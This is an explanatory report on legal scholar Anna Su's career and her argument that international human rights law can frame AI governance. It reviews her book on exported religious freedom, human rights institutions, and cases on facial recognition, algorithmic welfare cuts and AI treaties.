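# Anna Su on international human rights law as a framework for AI governance

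## Anna Su's career, her history of exported rights, and human rights law in brief

Anna Su is a legal scholar and historian of human rights at the University of Toronto. She studies international human rights law, which consists of the treaties, courts, UN bodies and interpretations that define human rights and bind states to respect them. In recent years she has asked how much this law can contribute to AI governance, by which she means the rules and institutions around building and using artificial intelligence, as distinct from the technical work of making a system safe. In her main text on the question, *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su 2022), she argues that human rights law has a place in AI governance but that its advocates should temper their expectations. Her earlier work was on religion, and in particular on how one human right came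 to appear in the constitutions of countries that the United States had occupied.

Su comes from the Philippines. Her 2023 curriculum vitae at the University of Toronto lists a law degree from Ateneo Law School in Metro Manila (2005) and a clerkship with Chief Justice Artemio Panganiban of the Philippine Supreme Court (2006–07). From July 2009 to June 2010 she advised the government's negotiators on constitutional questions in their peace talks with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed Muslim movement in the country's south. By then she was a graduate student at Harvard Law School, where she earned her doctorate in 2013. She joined the Toronto law faculty in 2014 and became an associate professor in 2019, with a courtesy appointment in history.

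Her formal connection with AI research is through the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a Toronto centre that studies the social effects of advanced technology. She was a faculty fellow there from 2021 to 2023. University of Toronto (2023) reported that she used the fellowship to study human rights as a means of governing AI and to design a course on new technologies and international law. She became a research lead in the fall of 2023. The institute renewed that post for 2025–26, as its article *Eight research leads drive SRI's mission forward with new projects* reports, although her curriculum vitae lists it as ending in 2025. The institute's *Research* page still gives her the title in its description of the Rights & AI Network, a working group that she convenes and that will meet monthly through the winter of 2027.

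### *Exporting Freedom*

The book began with the Moro conflict. As a master's student, Su wrote a paper on how an Islamic state might exist within a federal Philippines. Many commentators held that the government could not grant one because the constitution separates church and state. While researching the paper, she found that Filipino Muslim leaders had gone before the US Congress shortly before independence to ask, without success, that their territory be left out of the new country. She told Knaap (2017), in *Acts of Faith*, that in law school in Manila she had learned the doctrine of separation but none of its background, which included President McKinley's insistence on the principle in his instructions to the American colonial commission. A century later, the principle still limited what a Philippine government could offer a Muslim minority.

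In *Exporting Freedom* (Harvard University Press, 2016), Su argues that the promotion of religious freedom was part of the rise of the United States as a global power, and that much of today's international law on religious freedom has American origins. She told Turek (2016), in *5 Questions for Anna Su on her new book*, that there is "always a bit of both interest and principle at work". The book follows the right through six episodes: the Philippines after 1898, the League of Nations, Franklin Roosevelt's Four Freedoms and the founding of the UN, occupied Japan, the human rights diplomacy of the 1970s, and Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Su drew on officials' papers and government records, and she acknowledged to Turek that this top-down method left out how the laws affected people on the ground.

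In the Philippines, American officials' beliefs about church and state coincided with their practical interests. Under three centuries of Spanish rule, the Catholic Church had claimed many of the best lands, and grievances against the Spanish-affiliated hierarchy had helped to cause the revolt against Spain. American officials such as Secretary of War Elihu Root thought good government required the separation of church and state. They also faced an insurgency against American rule, and redistributing the friars' estates seemed likely to calm it. But the peace treaty with Spain restricted what they could do, and Catholics in the United States already suspected the occupation of being anti-Catholic. Theodore Roosevelt sent William Howard Taft, the colonial governor, to negotiate with the Vatican. The talks were inconclusive, as Weinberger recounts in *Religions Among Nations*, but Pope Leo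 XIII eventually created an autonomous Philippine church hierarchy and in effect endorsed American rule.

The same right had harsher consequences in the Muslim south. Leonard Wood, the military governor of Moro Province in the early 1900s, dismantled the union of religious and political authority in Muslim society while maintaining that he respected Muslims' freedom to worship. The sultan remained a religious head but lost his political power, and the datu, or local chief, kept his political position but lost any claim to divine right. According to Danchin's 2016 review essay, *Exceptional and Universal?*, legal reforms abolished the religious courts, introduced Western-style codes of procedure and privatized land. Wood could make his claim in good faith because the idea of religion he brought with him covered belief and worship but not courts or government.

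In Japan the occupiers had to decide what a religion was before they could free anyone to practise it. Japanese law classed Shinto as a non-religious practice, something like civic ritual, so American officials first had to understand it as a religion in order to disestablish it, as Gene Zubovich points out in Zubovich and Pearson (2016), *Book Review Forum*. The Shinto Directive of December 1945 then cut off all state support for Shinto and barred official documents from asserting the divine origins of the emperor. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, saw no contradiction between this programme and the spread of Christianity. At home, meanwhile, the Supreme Court was still working out what separation of church and state meant, and Americans disagreed about it. None of that disagreement went to Japan. What arrived, Su told Knaap, was "a very ossified version of religious freedom",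 which the Americans presented as a gift and without room for other interpretations. The new constitution banned any state funding that would benefit religious institutions, and Japan's Supreme Court later relaxed the ban on the ground that absolute separation is impossible. (Knaap's interview dates the ruling to 1997, but the description fits the court's 1977 judgment on a Shinto groundbreaking ceremony in the city of Tsu.)

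Iraq shows how little control a country can have over the rights it exports. American officials considered leaving Islam out of the interim constitution of 2004, although every Iraqi faction wanted it as the official religion. The final text made Islam the state religion and "a" source of legislation, a compromise between Shia and Kurdish negotiators. The permanent constitution of 2005 kept the clause on religious freedom. Su suspects that Iraqis would have adopted a similar guarantee without the United States, since many of them knew and valued the human rights movement's achievements. If she is right, the American origin of a legal text is weak evidence about who wants it.

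Reviewers who admired the book criticized it from opposite directions. Daniel Philpott, a political scientist, described its position as "power plus purpose" in The Immanent Frame's *Exporting Freedom* (2016). He found Su's stress on power most convincing for the three military occupations, but elsewhere he thought the right looked rather weak. After Congress made religious freedom a formal concern of foreign policy in the International Religious Freedom Act of 1998, trade and the war on terrorism regularly took precedence over it. The officials responsible spent their time on persecuted groups, such as the Bahá'ís in Iran, whose cause had little to do with American power. Philpott also objected that the history of US foreign policy cannot settle whether religious freedom is a universal right. A state may promote a sound principle for selfish reasons, and scholars have traced religious freedom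 to Christian thought of the first centuries.

This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from a right's origins that the right is false. It is less effective against Su, whose better-supported claim is that the version officials wrote into law was not neutral. The relevant evidence for that claim is what Wood did to the sultan and what the occupiers did to Shinto.

Danchin, a law professor at the University of Maryland, thought Su had richly documented, but not untangled, the paradox that Americans regard religious freedom as both peculiarly theirs and valid for everyone. Zubovich complained that the meaning of religious liberty barely changes in the book between the colonial Philippines and Iraq, although within the United States its defence passed from religious liberals to religious conservatives in that period. He suggested retiring the term. Su's remark about ossification is a partial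 defence. The official purpose changed from a civilizing mission to the promotion of democracy and then of human rights, but the formula that officials carried abroad may have stayed much the same.

Su published "Saving Faith: A Reply to Commentators" in the same 2016 volume of *Critical Analysis of Law* as Danchin's essay, and she explained her position to Knaap the following year. She said some critical scholars were disappointed that she did not go further. She thinks religious freedom is good and that "it's not just power play all the way down". Governments promote other human rights, so she sees no reason for them to ignore this one. She also distinguishes imposing a clause on an occupied country from an ambassador speaking up for imprisoned dissenters, which she considers relatively benign. She thinks abandoning the whole enterprise would be "unrealistic and unhelpful". Her remarks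 make her commitments plain, but they do not really answer Danchin's question of how a right so closely bound to one nation's history can also hold for everybody.

Su draws few explicit connections between this history and AI, and her 2022 article does not cite the book in its footnotes. She comes closest when she calls the worry about Western imposition understandable and answers it by pointing out that local and regional courts adapt rights. She also borrows the phrase "digital colonialism" to describe a world where Europe and North America issue many of the guidelines on AI ethics and Africa and Latin America go unrepresented. In her 2023 book review, *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights*, she turns to a different history, the development of privacy law, and concludes from it that technology companies and their products are not inevitable.

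Two further connections seem fair, though both are inferences. In Japan, the trouble came from exporting a right without the debate that surrounded it at home. In 2022, Su preferred human rights terms to a company's own ethical vocabulary partly because people in many places had debated them for years, and the exported right lacked that debate. The second connection is her attitude. She called the book "a cautionary tale" but not one of despair, and she sees human rights law as a tool for governing AI in much the same way. The parallel is limited because the exporters in the book were governments, some with an army in the country, whereas private companies build much of today's AI, and human rights law applies to companies only indirectly.

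### How human rights law works

The foundation of modern human rights law is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948. Americans had considerable influence on it. Eleanor Roosevelt thought it needed no provision on minority rights because "minority questions did not exist in the American continent", as Danchin quotes her. The Declaration sets out its rights in thirty articles. It is not a treaty and did not by itself bind any state, but lawyers widely accept that parts of it, such as the ban on torture, now bind all states as customary law, which develops from practices that states follow consistently and regard as obligatory.

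States turned most of the Declaration into treaty law in 1966 with two covenants, both in force since 1976. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects rights including privacy, freedom of expression and religion, fair trial and equality before the law. States that join it must respect and ensure those rights immediately. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers rights such as work, social security, health and education, is less strict. States must work towards fully realizing these rights with the resources they have, though they may not discriminate in doing so. Neither covenant mentions AI. Su does not see this as a problem, and wrote in her 2023 review that there is "no AI exceptionalism for human rights", just as there is none in contract or tort law.

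Most of these rights are not absolute, so courts often have to decide when a state may restrict one. If police scanned the faces of everyone in a public square, a court would ask whether the scanning interferes with privacy, whether a clear enough law authorizes it, whether it serves a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and whether it is necessary and proportionate to that aim. The last question usually decides the case, and it is the one judges disagree about most, so the outcome can be hard to predict even though the test is established.

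Each covenant binds the states that ratify it, and more than 170 have done so. The United States and China have each ratified only one, which matters for AI. The United States ratified the covenant on civil and political rights in 1992, on terms that prevent people from relying on it directly in American courts, and has never ratified the covenant on economic and social rights. China ratified the economic and social covenant in 2001 but has only signed the civil and political one. The legal scholar Louis Henkin, whom Danchin quotes, remarked that for the United States human rights law was "for export only".

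Companies cannot join either covenant. States that have joined must protect people against abuses by private parties as well as by their own officials, so human rights law normally applies to companies through national legislation, regulators and courts. In 2011 the UN adopted its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which states should protect rights, companies should respect them, and victims should have access to a remedy. These principles are not legally enforceable, as Su notes in the 2022 article, but many corporations have built procedures around them.

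There is no world court of human rights. At the UN, a committee of independent experts monitors each covenant. The committees examine states' reports on themselves, publish general comments on what particular rights mean, and hear complaints from individuals, but only against states that have separately agreed to the procedure. Their conclusions carry authority as interpretation but are not binding like a court's judgment, and a government that ignores them risks little beyond its reputation. The UN Human Rights Council, which is made up of governments, appoints special rapporteurs, unpaid experts who investigate a theme or a country and report in public.

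Regional courts have more power. The European Court of Human Rights hears cases from individuals who have exhausted the remedies in their own country, and its judgments bind the state concerned. A committee of governments then supervises whether the state complies, for example by paying compensation or changing a law. The Americas and Africa also have human rights courts, but individuals find them harder to reach. Asia, including Japan, China and the Philippines, has none. Chatham House, the London policy institute, lists mechanisms for oversight and accountability among the things human rights can bring to AI governance. How useful those mechanisms are depends a good deal on where the affected person lives. Su writes that international enforcement is "nonexistent" beyond the power to stigmatize, though she allows that the European system may do better.

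Lawyers call standards like the Guiding Principles soft law because governments or organizations agree on them in writing without taking on a legal duty. Both binding law and soft law now exist for AI. *UN Global Digital Compact*, by the digital rights group Access Now, lists events of 2024 that include a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and two UN General Assembly resolutions recognizing that AI affects human rights. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The resolutions address every UN member but do not legally oblige any of them to act. Soft law can become binding, as when states wrote the contents of the Universal Declaration into the covenants, but that took eighteen years.

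## The case for using human rights law to govern AI

Su first presented her argument in a lunchtime talk at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics on 12 February 2020. The article of the same title came out in November 2022, about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. It therefore deals mostly with software that makes or informs one kind of decision, such as a risk score that a judge consults at sentencing or a filter for job applicants. Su also places artificial general intelligence "very much in the far future". That forecast looks poor now, but her legal argument depends little on it.

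When Su gave the talk, there was a lot of guidance on AI but very little law. She cites an inventory by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, which had counted 167 statements of AI ethics by April 2020, from companies, professional bodies, governments and international organizations. Su thinks the imbalance arose because many American technology companies preferred to regulate themselves, and many people in industry and government believed that law was too slow and would stifle innovation. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after a public backlash against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone imagery. Critics accused the company of acting only because of the backlash. The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal when the article appeared.

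But many of these documents, including China's first national statement on AI ethics in 2021, referred to human rights. Su reasoned that since so many bodies already appealed to human rights, human rights law could serve as a common framework for reading and comparing their promises. However, Chatham House found that many sets of AI principles never mention human rights, and that of those that do, only about 15 percent use them as a framework.

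### Definitions that courts have already argued over

Su thinks the biggest advantage of human rights law is that the meaning of its terms is more settled than that of terms in ethics codes. A code that promises fairness means little until someone defines fairness, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Su cites, has counted at least 21 definitions. Local campaigners, advocates and judges have argued for decades over what equality, non-discrimination and the right to health require, and courts such as the European Court of Human Rights have issued authoritative interpretations. People still disagree, but over a range of meanings that is "circumscribed to an intelligible degree". Su, crediting the legal scholar Karen Yeung, expects that designers could therefore learn in advance what would trigger a legal duty, and that the people affected could hold them to it afterwards.

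A hypothetical example, not taken from Su, illustrates how much human rights law can help govern AI. Suppose a court uses a tool to predict who will reoffend, and the tool assesses 100 people from each of two ethnic groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 80% | 80% |
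| Recall (share of reoffenders the tool flags) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders the tool flags) | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The developer can truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable in both groups and that the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. A person in Group A who will never reoffend can reply, just as truthfully, that the tool is four times as likely to flag them wrongly as a similar person in Group B. Neither has made a mistake. If *r* is the share of a group that reoffends, then

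false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × *r* / (1 − *r*).

With precision and recall both at 80%, the false positive rate is 0.2 × *r* / (1 − *r*), which is 20% for Group A and 5% for Group B. If the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool wrongly flags some people, equal precision and equal recall guarantee unequal false positive rates. The developer could close the gap by flagging 12 more people in Group B who will not reoffend, but that would lower precision there to 50% and harm those 12 people only to make the rates match.

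Non-discrimination law settles some of this dispute. It applies because ethnicity is a protected ground, and the authority cannot defend itself by saying that nobody intended the difference. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), a case about Roma children placed in special schools, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that statistics can create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the state must then rebut. A gap of 20% against 5% could well create that presumption. The authority would then have to show that the tool serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Equal precision would be part of that defence but would not be enough, since judges would also want to know what happens to people after a flag, whether they can contest it and whether a less harmful method would work.

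The law does not settle which error rate judges should treat as the disadvantage, or how large a gap they should tolerate. Nor does it settle whether a difference in reoffending can justify the gap when the reoffending figures may record arrests, which partly reflect where the police choose to patrol. Neither covenant gives engineers a numerical target. Su's modest claim still holds, because the law, unlike most ethics codes, excludes certain excuses and determines who has to justify what.

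Britain's Court of Appeal took roughly this approach in *Bridges* (2020), when it held that South Wales Police had breached a statutory equality duty because the force never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The judges required a check but did not specify how to measure bias. A ruling like this also depends on somebody discovering the problem. The equality committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

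A more general doubt is whether human rights law is clear enough to guide AI governance. In *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Lane (2022), an international lawyer at the University of Groningen, examined 99 laws, policies and sets of principles that bear on AI. She found that the primary sources of international human rights law did not expressly mention AI, few authoritative interpretations addressed it, and no international court had ruled on it. The uncertainty was greatest for private businesses and for rights other than privacy. Victims could not tell when they had a claim, and companies could not tell which standards to follow. Lane cites Su's article in her first footnote as a guide to the pitfalls of a human rights approach.

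Su wanted human rights law to give content to vague AI principles, whereas Lane found that many AI initiatives, despite their faults, help to show what human rights law requires. The two views are compatible, and Su herself praises a set of position statements by the network equipment maker Cisco for linking the effects of AI to particular articles of the Universal Declaration. But Lane's evidence suggests that in 2022 human rights law offered less ready guidance on AI than Su implied.

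A court and a UN expert have since supplied some of that content. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russian authorities had violated the rights to privacy and free expression by using facial recognition against a peaceful protester. In a report published by the United Nations (2024), the special rapporteur on racism set out the human rights standards that apply to racial discrimination by AI. Both interpreted existing rights, as Su had expected.

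Su responds to the charge that human rights impose Western values by arguing that the work of domestic and regional courts has given these rights "a kind of acceptance through local adoption". Companies, by contrast, usually write their codes in-house and consult few of the people their products will affect.

The comparison is convincing, because African and Latin American governments have joined the covenants and set up regional courts but had no say in Google's principles. The reply is weaker for places where independent courts do little to adapt rights to local conditions. It also creates some tension with the argument from definitions, because a developer who sells in forty countries can rely less on a single meaning of equality if courts adapt it freely. Su accepts much of this variation, and writes in her conclusion that the biggest contribution of human rights law is to let local approaches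 develop within a general framework.

### A common vocabulary for rival states

Su's second argument concerns whether a general framework can hold when governments are competing. The British investor Ian Hogarth coined the term "AI nationalism" in 2017 for a new kind of geopolitics driven by machine learning. In Su's account, states treat AI as a strategic race and promote the companies on their own territory, such as Baidu in China and Google in the United States. They also want a say in the values built into the technology. President Emmanuel Macron told *WIRED* that France had to be among the leaders if it wanted to defend its own approach to privacy. Governments in such a race have less reason to agree on rules that might slow their companies.

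The result is regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or designing an activity so that it falls under the weakest available rules. A company whose hiring software would need an independent audit in one country might develop and sell it from another that requires nothing. Su gives no example of a company that did this, so she supports this point less well than her account of the race.

Under Su's proposal, countries would still write their own rules for facial recognition, medical diagnosis or online content, but those rules would have to be consistent with the same human rights principles and case law. She does not propose a world regulator. Countries without an AI industry would gain a voice through human rights institutions. Chatham House adds that geopolitical deadlock makes a new global agreement on values unlikely, which makes the existing agreement on human rights more valuable.

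The most direct test of this approach is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026), a 46-member organization separate from the EU, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Negotiators took its vocabulary from human rights law, much as Su recommended. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and the United Kingdom, but not China.

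Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. Eunews explains that the convention enters into force three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three. Fifteen member states had signed by October but none had ratified, so the treaty was still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

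The convention's treatment of private companies also leaves room for arbitrage. It covers public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private activity, but it can do so either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to declarations in the Treaty Database, Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for other measures. Two parties could therefore comply with the treaty and still treat the same company quite differently. Access Now reports that some even called for leaving private actors out by default, and it objects that the final text is full of exemptions, including broad ones for national security and defence.

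States agreed more easily at the UN Human Rights Council, whose resolutions aren't binding. On 6 October 2026 the Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. It was the Council's first detailed resolution solely on AI and human rights, and thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored it. The legal scholar Yuval Shany describes it in *Towards a global AI human rights law*, written for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The resolution reaffirms that international law applies to the design, development and use of AI. Its preamble lists privacy, non-discrimination and political participation among the rights at risk, and it calls on states to take "appropriate measures" against harm, allowing for differences in national context and capacity. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it "falls short in several ways".

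The resolution is mixed evidence for Su's argument. It suggests that states with very different political systems can discuss AI in the language of human rights, but its passage without a vote shows only that no member insisted on one. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, had stopped taking part in the Council's work in 2025. Its government has also become openly hostile to the kind of rules that a shared vocabulary is supposed to support. On returning to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's Executive Order 14110, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. The following month, Vice President J. D. Vance told the AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under the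 previous president, but signing without ratifying commits a country to very little.

A shared vocabulary can also hide disagreement. *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, published by Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights as its author's personal view, argues that effective regulation requires a single jurisdiction to have three things: the power to enforce rules on the main developers, a strong domestic AI industry, and a commitment to rights that constrains the state itself. China, the United States and the EU each have at most two. China's data protection law resembles Europe's on paper, but the Chinese state can still access data without meaningful independent oversight. If this is right, the reference to human rights in China's AI ethics norms, which Su found telling, is weak evidence of common ground.

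Su claimed only that human rights law could address arbitrage "even if only partially", and events since 2022 support that qualification. Human rights law has helped states draft texts together, but it has not changed the incentives that AI nationalism creates. Controlling market access is a stronger answer to arbitrage. The EU applies its AI Act to companies that place systems on the European market, wherever they are based, so a company gains little by moving unless it also gives up its European customers. The Act is regional legislation with human rights among its stated purposes, which is close to the kind of law Su recommends in her third argument.

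### Holding companies and governments to account

Public and private actors are often so entangled in AI that rules for only one group will miss part of the problem. Su gives the example of SenseNets, a Chinese company whose facial recognition and crowd analysis products have been central to mass surveillance in Xinjiang. Another Chinese company, SenseTime, owned 49 percent of SenseNets and in 2018 entered a research partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which indirectly linked an American university to a Chinese policing programme.

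The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, drawn up by the UN special representative John Ruggie, at least address both governments and businesses. Hiring software illustrates their three pillars. Under "Protect", a government has to prevent abuses by businesses, for example with a law against discriminatory recruitment and a regulator able to inspect the software. Under "Respect", the employer should avoid causing harm, and the developer should try to prevent or mitigate harm directly linked to its product through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to that harm. The developer's responsibility therefore continues after it sells the software. Chatham House points out that this responsibility extends to everyone a company's operations affect, in any country. Under "Remedy", a rejected applicant needs somewhere to complain and a realistic prospect of redress.

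The principles do not bind companies, so Su favors "a domestic legal regime that is informed by" international human rights law. She thinks this is better than company ethics codes, even though international enforcement is weak. The codes are voluntary, and many are too vague to apply or too narrow for the range of people AI affects. They also tend to focus on technical features, such as whether a system can explain its output, and leave out larger social questions. A statute can give outsiders the right to hold a company accountable. It also matters that human rights inform the statute, because a government can pass an AI law that protects only its industry or its police.

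Remedy is the weakest pillar. In 2025, a UN working group reported on organizations that buy AI rather than develop it, as Sanchez-Graells explains in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*. A summary of its findings, *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), lists opaque complaint procedures, legal barriers and limited corporate accountability, and recommends shifting the burden of proof to AI providers. That would help the rejected applicant a good deal, because the provider usually holds the evidence about how the software works.

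Having human rights in domestic law is not enough either. The United Kingdom has had a Human Rights Act since 1998, yet parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described the law on AI as "patchy and confused". The committee said developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, although these users are often less able to identify risks. The committee, whose special adviser was Karen Yeung, called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

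Su's argument ought to apply well in Canada, where she works. Canada has ratified both UN human rights covenants and has a constitutional charter of rights, human rights commissions and independent courts. In *Nevsun Resources v. Araya* (2020), its Supreme Court allowed Eritrean workers who alleged torture to sue a Canadian mining company in Canada. The workers relied on customary international law, and the court left open the possibility that a company can be liable for breaking it.

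Legislation on AI has been much harder to obtain. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. Canada signed the Council of Europe convention the following month but had not ratified it by October 2026. The government's new national plan, *AI for All*, was a strategy, not a statute. The head of the Canadian Human Rights Commission responded to the plan on 8 June with a statement, *Artificial intelligence should benefit everyone* (2026).

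The Senate of Canada's human rights committee had been studying the subject since February. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, it reports that AI is already changing workplaces, schools and public services, for better and worse, though its net effect on jobs is unclear. The committee identifies problems including workplace surveillance, algorithmic discrimination and "the absence of meaningful accountability mechanisms". That last finding counts against the view that general human rights law is sufficient, because Canada already has plenty of such law.

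Others have begun to fill the gaps piecemeal. In November 2026 Saskatchewan introduced a bill that would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances. The province calls it Canada's first legislative framework for deceptive AI (Kervin, 2026, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*). The same month, the CBA National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026) covered a report urging the government to regulate police use of facial recognition and predictive policing. If other provinces follow with different rules, Canada could face a small version of the arbitrage problem within its borders.

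None of this favours ethics codes over law, so Su's comparison still holds. But she compares a company code with a working legal regime, and in 2026 Canadians had only parts of such a regime. Human rights law can show what statute a country ought to pass, but the legislature may still not pass it.

Human rights law can treat the failure to act as a wrong in itself, which an ethics code cannot do. Hubert (2026), in *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, makes this argument about Canada's AI strategy. She relies on the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. In her view, this right includes taking part in decisions about science, so a state must inform the public and seek its views before a consequential technology comes into wide use. Canadians have had the most influence over where companies put data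 centres, which is decided long after the companies have settled what AI is for and who bears its risks. Hubert considers this a human rights problem as well as a policy failure, and she places the duty to correct it mainly on the state. Her reading of the right is ambitious, and no court has yet enforced it against a government over AI.

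## The case for expecting less of human rights law

Su discusses three weaknesses of human rights law in the second half of her article. It is hard to enforce, it tends not to address economic and political causes, and companies can use its procedures for their own ends. Critics had already raised all three against human rights in general. Su applies them to AI and accepts much of each.

### Where a victim can go to court

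Su expects companies to put commercial interests ahead of voluntary human rights commitments when the two conflict. Victims then need a court, and her first example of a court that helped is from Arkansas.

For about seventeen years, Arkansas state nurses used their own judgment to decide how many hours of paid help a disabled person on a low income needed at home. In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services gave that decision to an algorithm. It used answers to a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers, each with a set number of hours, and nurses could not change the tier. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she could not prepare meals, and had to remain in soiled clothing. Jones and six others sued. In February 2017 a judge temporarily barred the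 department from reassessing them or cutting their hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the order that November. Chief Justice Kemp (2017), in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, agreed that money could not make up for what they had suffered.

Su attributes the order to a federal court, but these were state courts applying state law. The department's public notice had announced a merger of two programmes and a higher rate for personal care, and a later letter told patients that their services would stay the same. The judge thought the plaintiffs would probably show that this broke Arkansas's rules on public notice, and did not base the decision on human rights law.

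That limited what the plaintiffs could win, because the department could fix the fault by giving proper notice. In May 2018 the judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it did. The department tried an emergency rule, which the judge suspended, then took public comments, held five hearings and adopted the algorithm again. The judge lifted the ban that October, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt-of-court order*. The department switched to a different method in January 2019, and by April about 30 people had told Legal Aid of Arkansas that they had lost their place in the programme. A right to adequate care might have let the plaintiffs challenge the cuts themselves, but the United States has never ratified the covenant on economic and social rights.

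Human rights law did more in Su's British example. South Wales Police had scanned an estimated 500,000 faces at about 50 deployments of live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near two of the deployments, sued. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had violated his right to private life because no clear guidance controlled where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on the watchlist. The court declared the use unlawful, but it found the effect on Bridges proportionate and did not ban the technology, so a police force that wrote better rules could continue using it.

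London's Metropolitan Police did write more detailed rules, and two people challenged them. One was Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker. Officers stopped him near London Bridge in February 2024 after the software matched him to a picture of his brother, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The other, Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the cameras discourage lawful protest. The High Court rejected their challenge on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. The judges held that the policy, unlike the rules in *Bridges*, limited officers' discretion enough, because it specified three kinds of deployment and who could go on a watchlist.

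The claimants did not argue that the scanning was unnecessary or disproportionate, so the court never decided whether it was, as William Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. Thompson said he would seek to appeal. The claimants' account, Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, says the lawsuit led to a policy review, after which the police stopped putting "victims" and "associates" of wanted people on watchlists. It also says the force paid Thompson a settlement.

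Litigation did not reduce the scanning. The Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, by Big Brother Watch's count. Two months after the judgment, the force announced that it would put cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the West End and Soho. During an earlier six-month trial in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). London now has clearer rules for facial recognition because of litigation, but the judgment also makes expansion easier to defend.

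A Uyghur in Xinjiang has no court comparable to these. Su finds no clear legal remedy against a surveillance supplier such as SenseNets, apart from mobilizing public opinion. Even that can fail at the UN. In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity, and in October the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the report. The closest thing to a penalty came from trade law. In 2019 the United States, citing abuses in Xinjiang, restricted exports to SenseTime, which had earlier held a stake in SenseNets. The restrictions had some force, but they depended on a rival government's willingness to act and gave the victims no hearing.

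Su's reply draws partly on Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer and former UN special rapporteur, who argues that international and local movements need each other and that international advocacy alone can be counterproductive. Human rights law gives both kinds of movement a vocabulary and places to use it. Su leaves open whether that is enough, and in Xinjiang it plainly has not been. But a company's ethics code would not have helped there either, so the failure is more a reason to expect less of human rights law than to reject Su's preference for it over voluntary codes.

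### What a successful lawsuit leaves in place

Samuel Moyn, a historian and legal scholar, has made the best-known version of the structural critique, which is that human rights law repairs individual wrongs and leaves their economic and political causes in place. In *Not Enough* (2018), he argues that social rights aim at sufficiency, meaning a minimum of food, housing, health care and similar goods for everyone. Because these rights set no limit on how much more the rich may have, a government could meet every such obligation while inequality kept growing. Moyn does not blame human rights for the free-market policies that spread from the 1970s, but he calls the movement a "powerless companion" to them because he thinks it had little with which to oppose them.

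Su extends the argument to the surveillance economy, in which companies profit from collecting data about people. Someone like Bridges can invoke the right to private life against the police, but his case does not affect the businesses that make facial recognition cheap and common. She also cites the legal scholar Barrie Sander, who argues that much human rights thinking has an "abstract individualism" that neglects differences in power.

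*Bridges* illustrates this well, although Su does not use the example. When the judges considered proportionality, they weighed the actual and expected benefits of the whole scheme against the impact on Bridges alone. The benefits were potentially great and the impact on him was minor, so the police won on that point. But the scheme had scanned perhaps half a million faces. A court that compares the total benefit with the harm to one person can approve almost any number of small intrusions.

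Welfare cases raise the same difficulty. According to the Arkansas plaintiffs' own figures, the algorithm cut hours for 47 percent of the people in the programme and raised them for 43 percent. A suit by seven people who lost hours could not settle how much care the state should fund or how to divide it. Alston has warned that arguments about fair procedure in digital welfare systems can distract from the policies those systems carry out. Su cites research finding that court enforcement of social rights in poorer countries has tended to benefit the middle and upper classes, although those rights exist largely for the poor.

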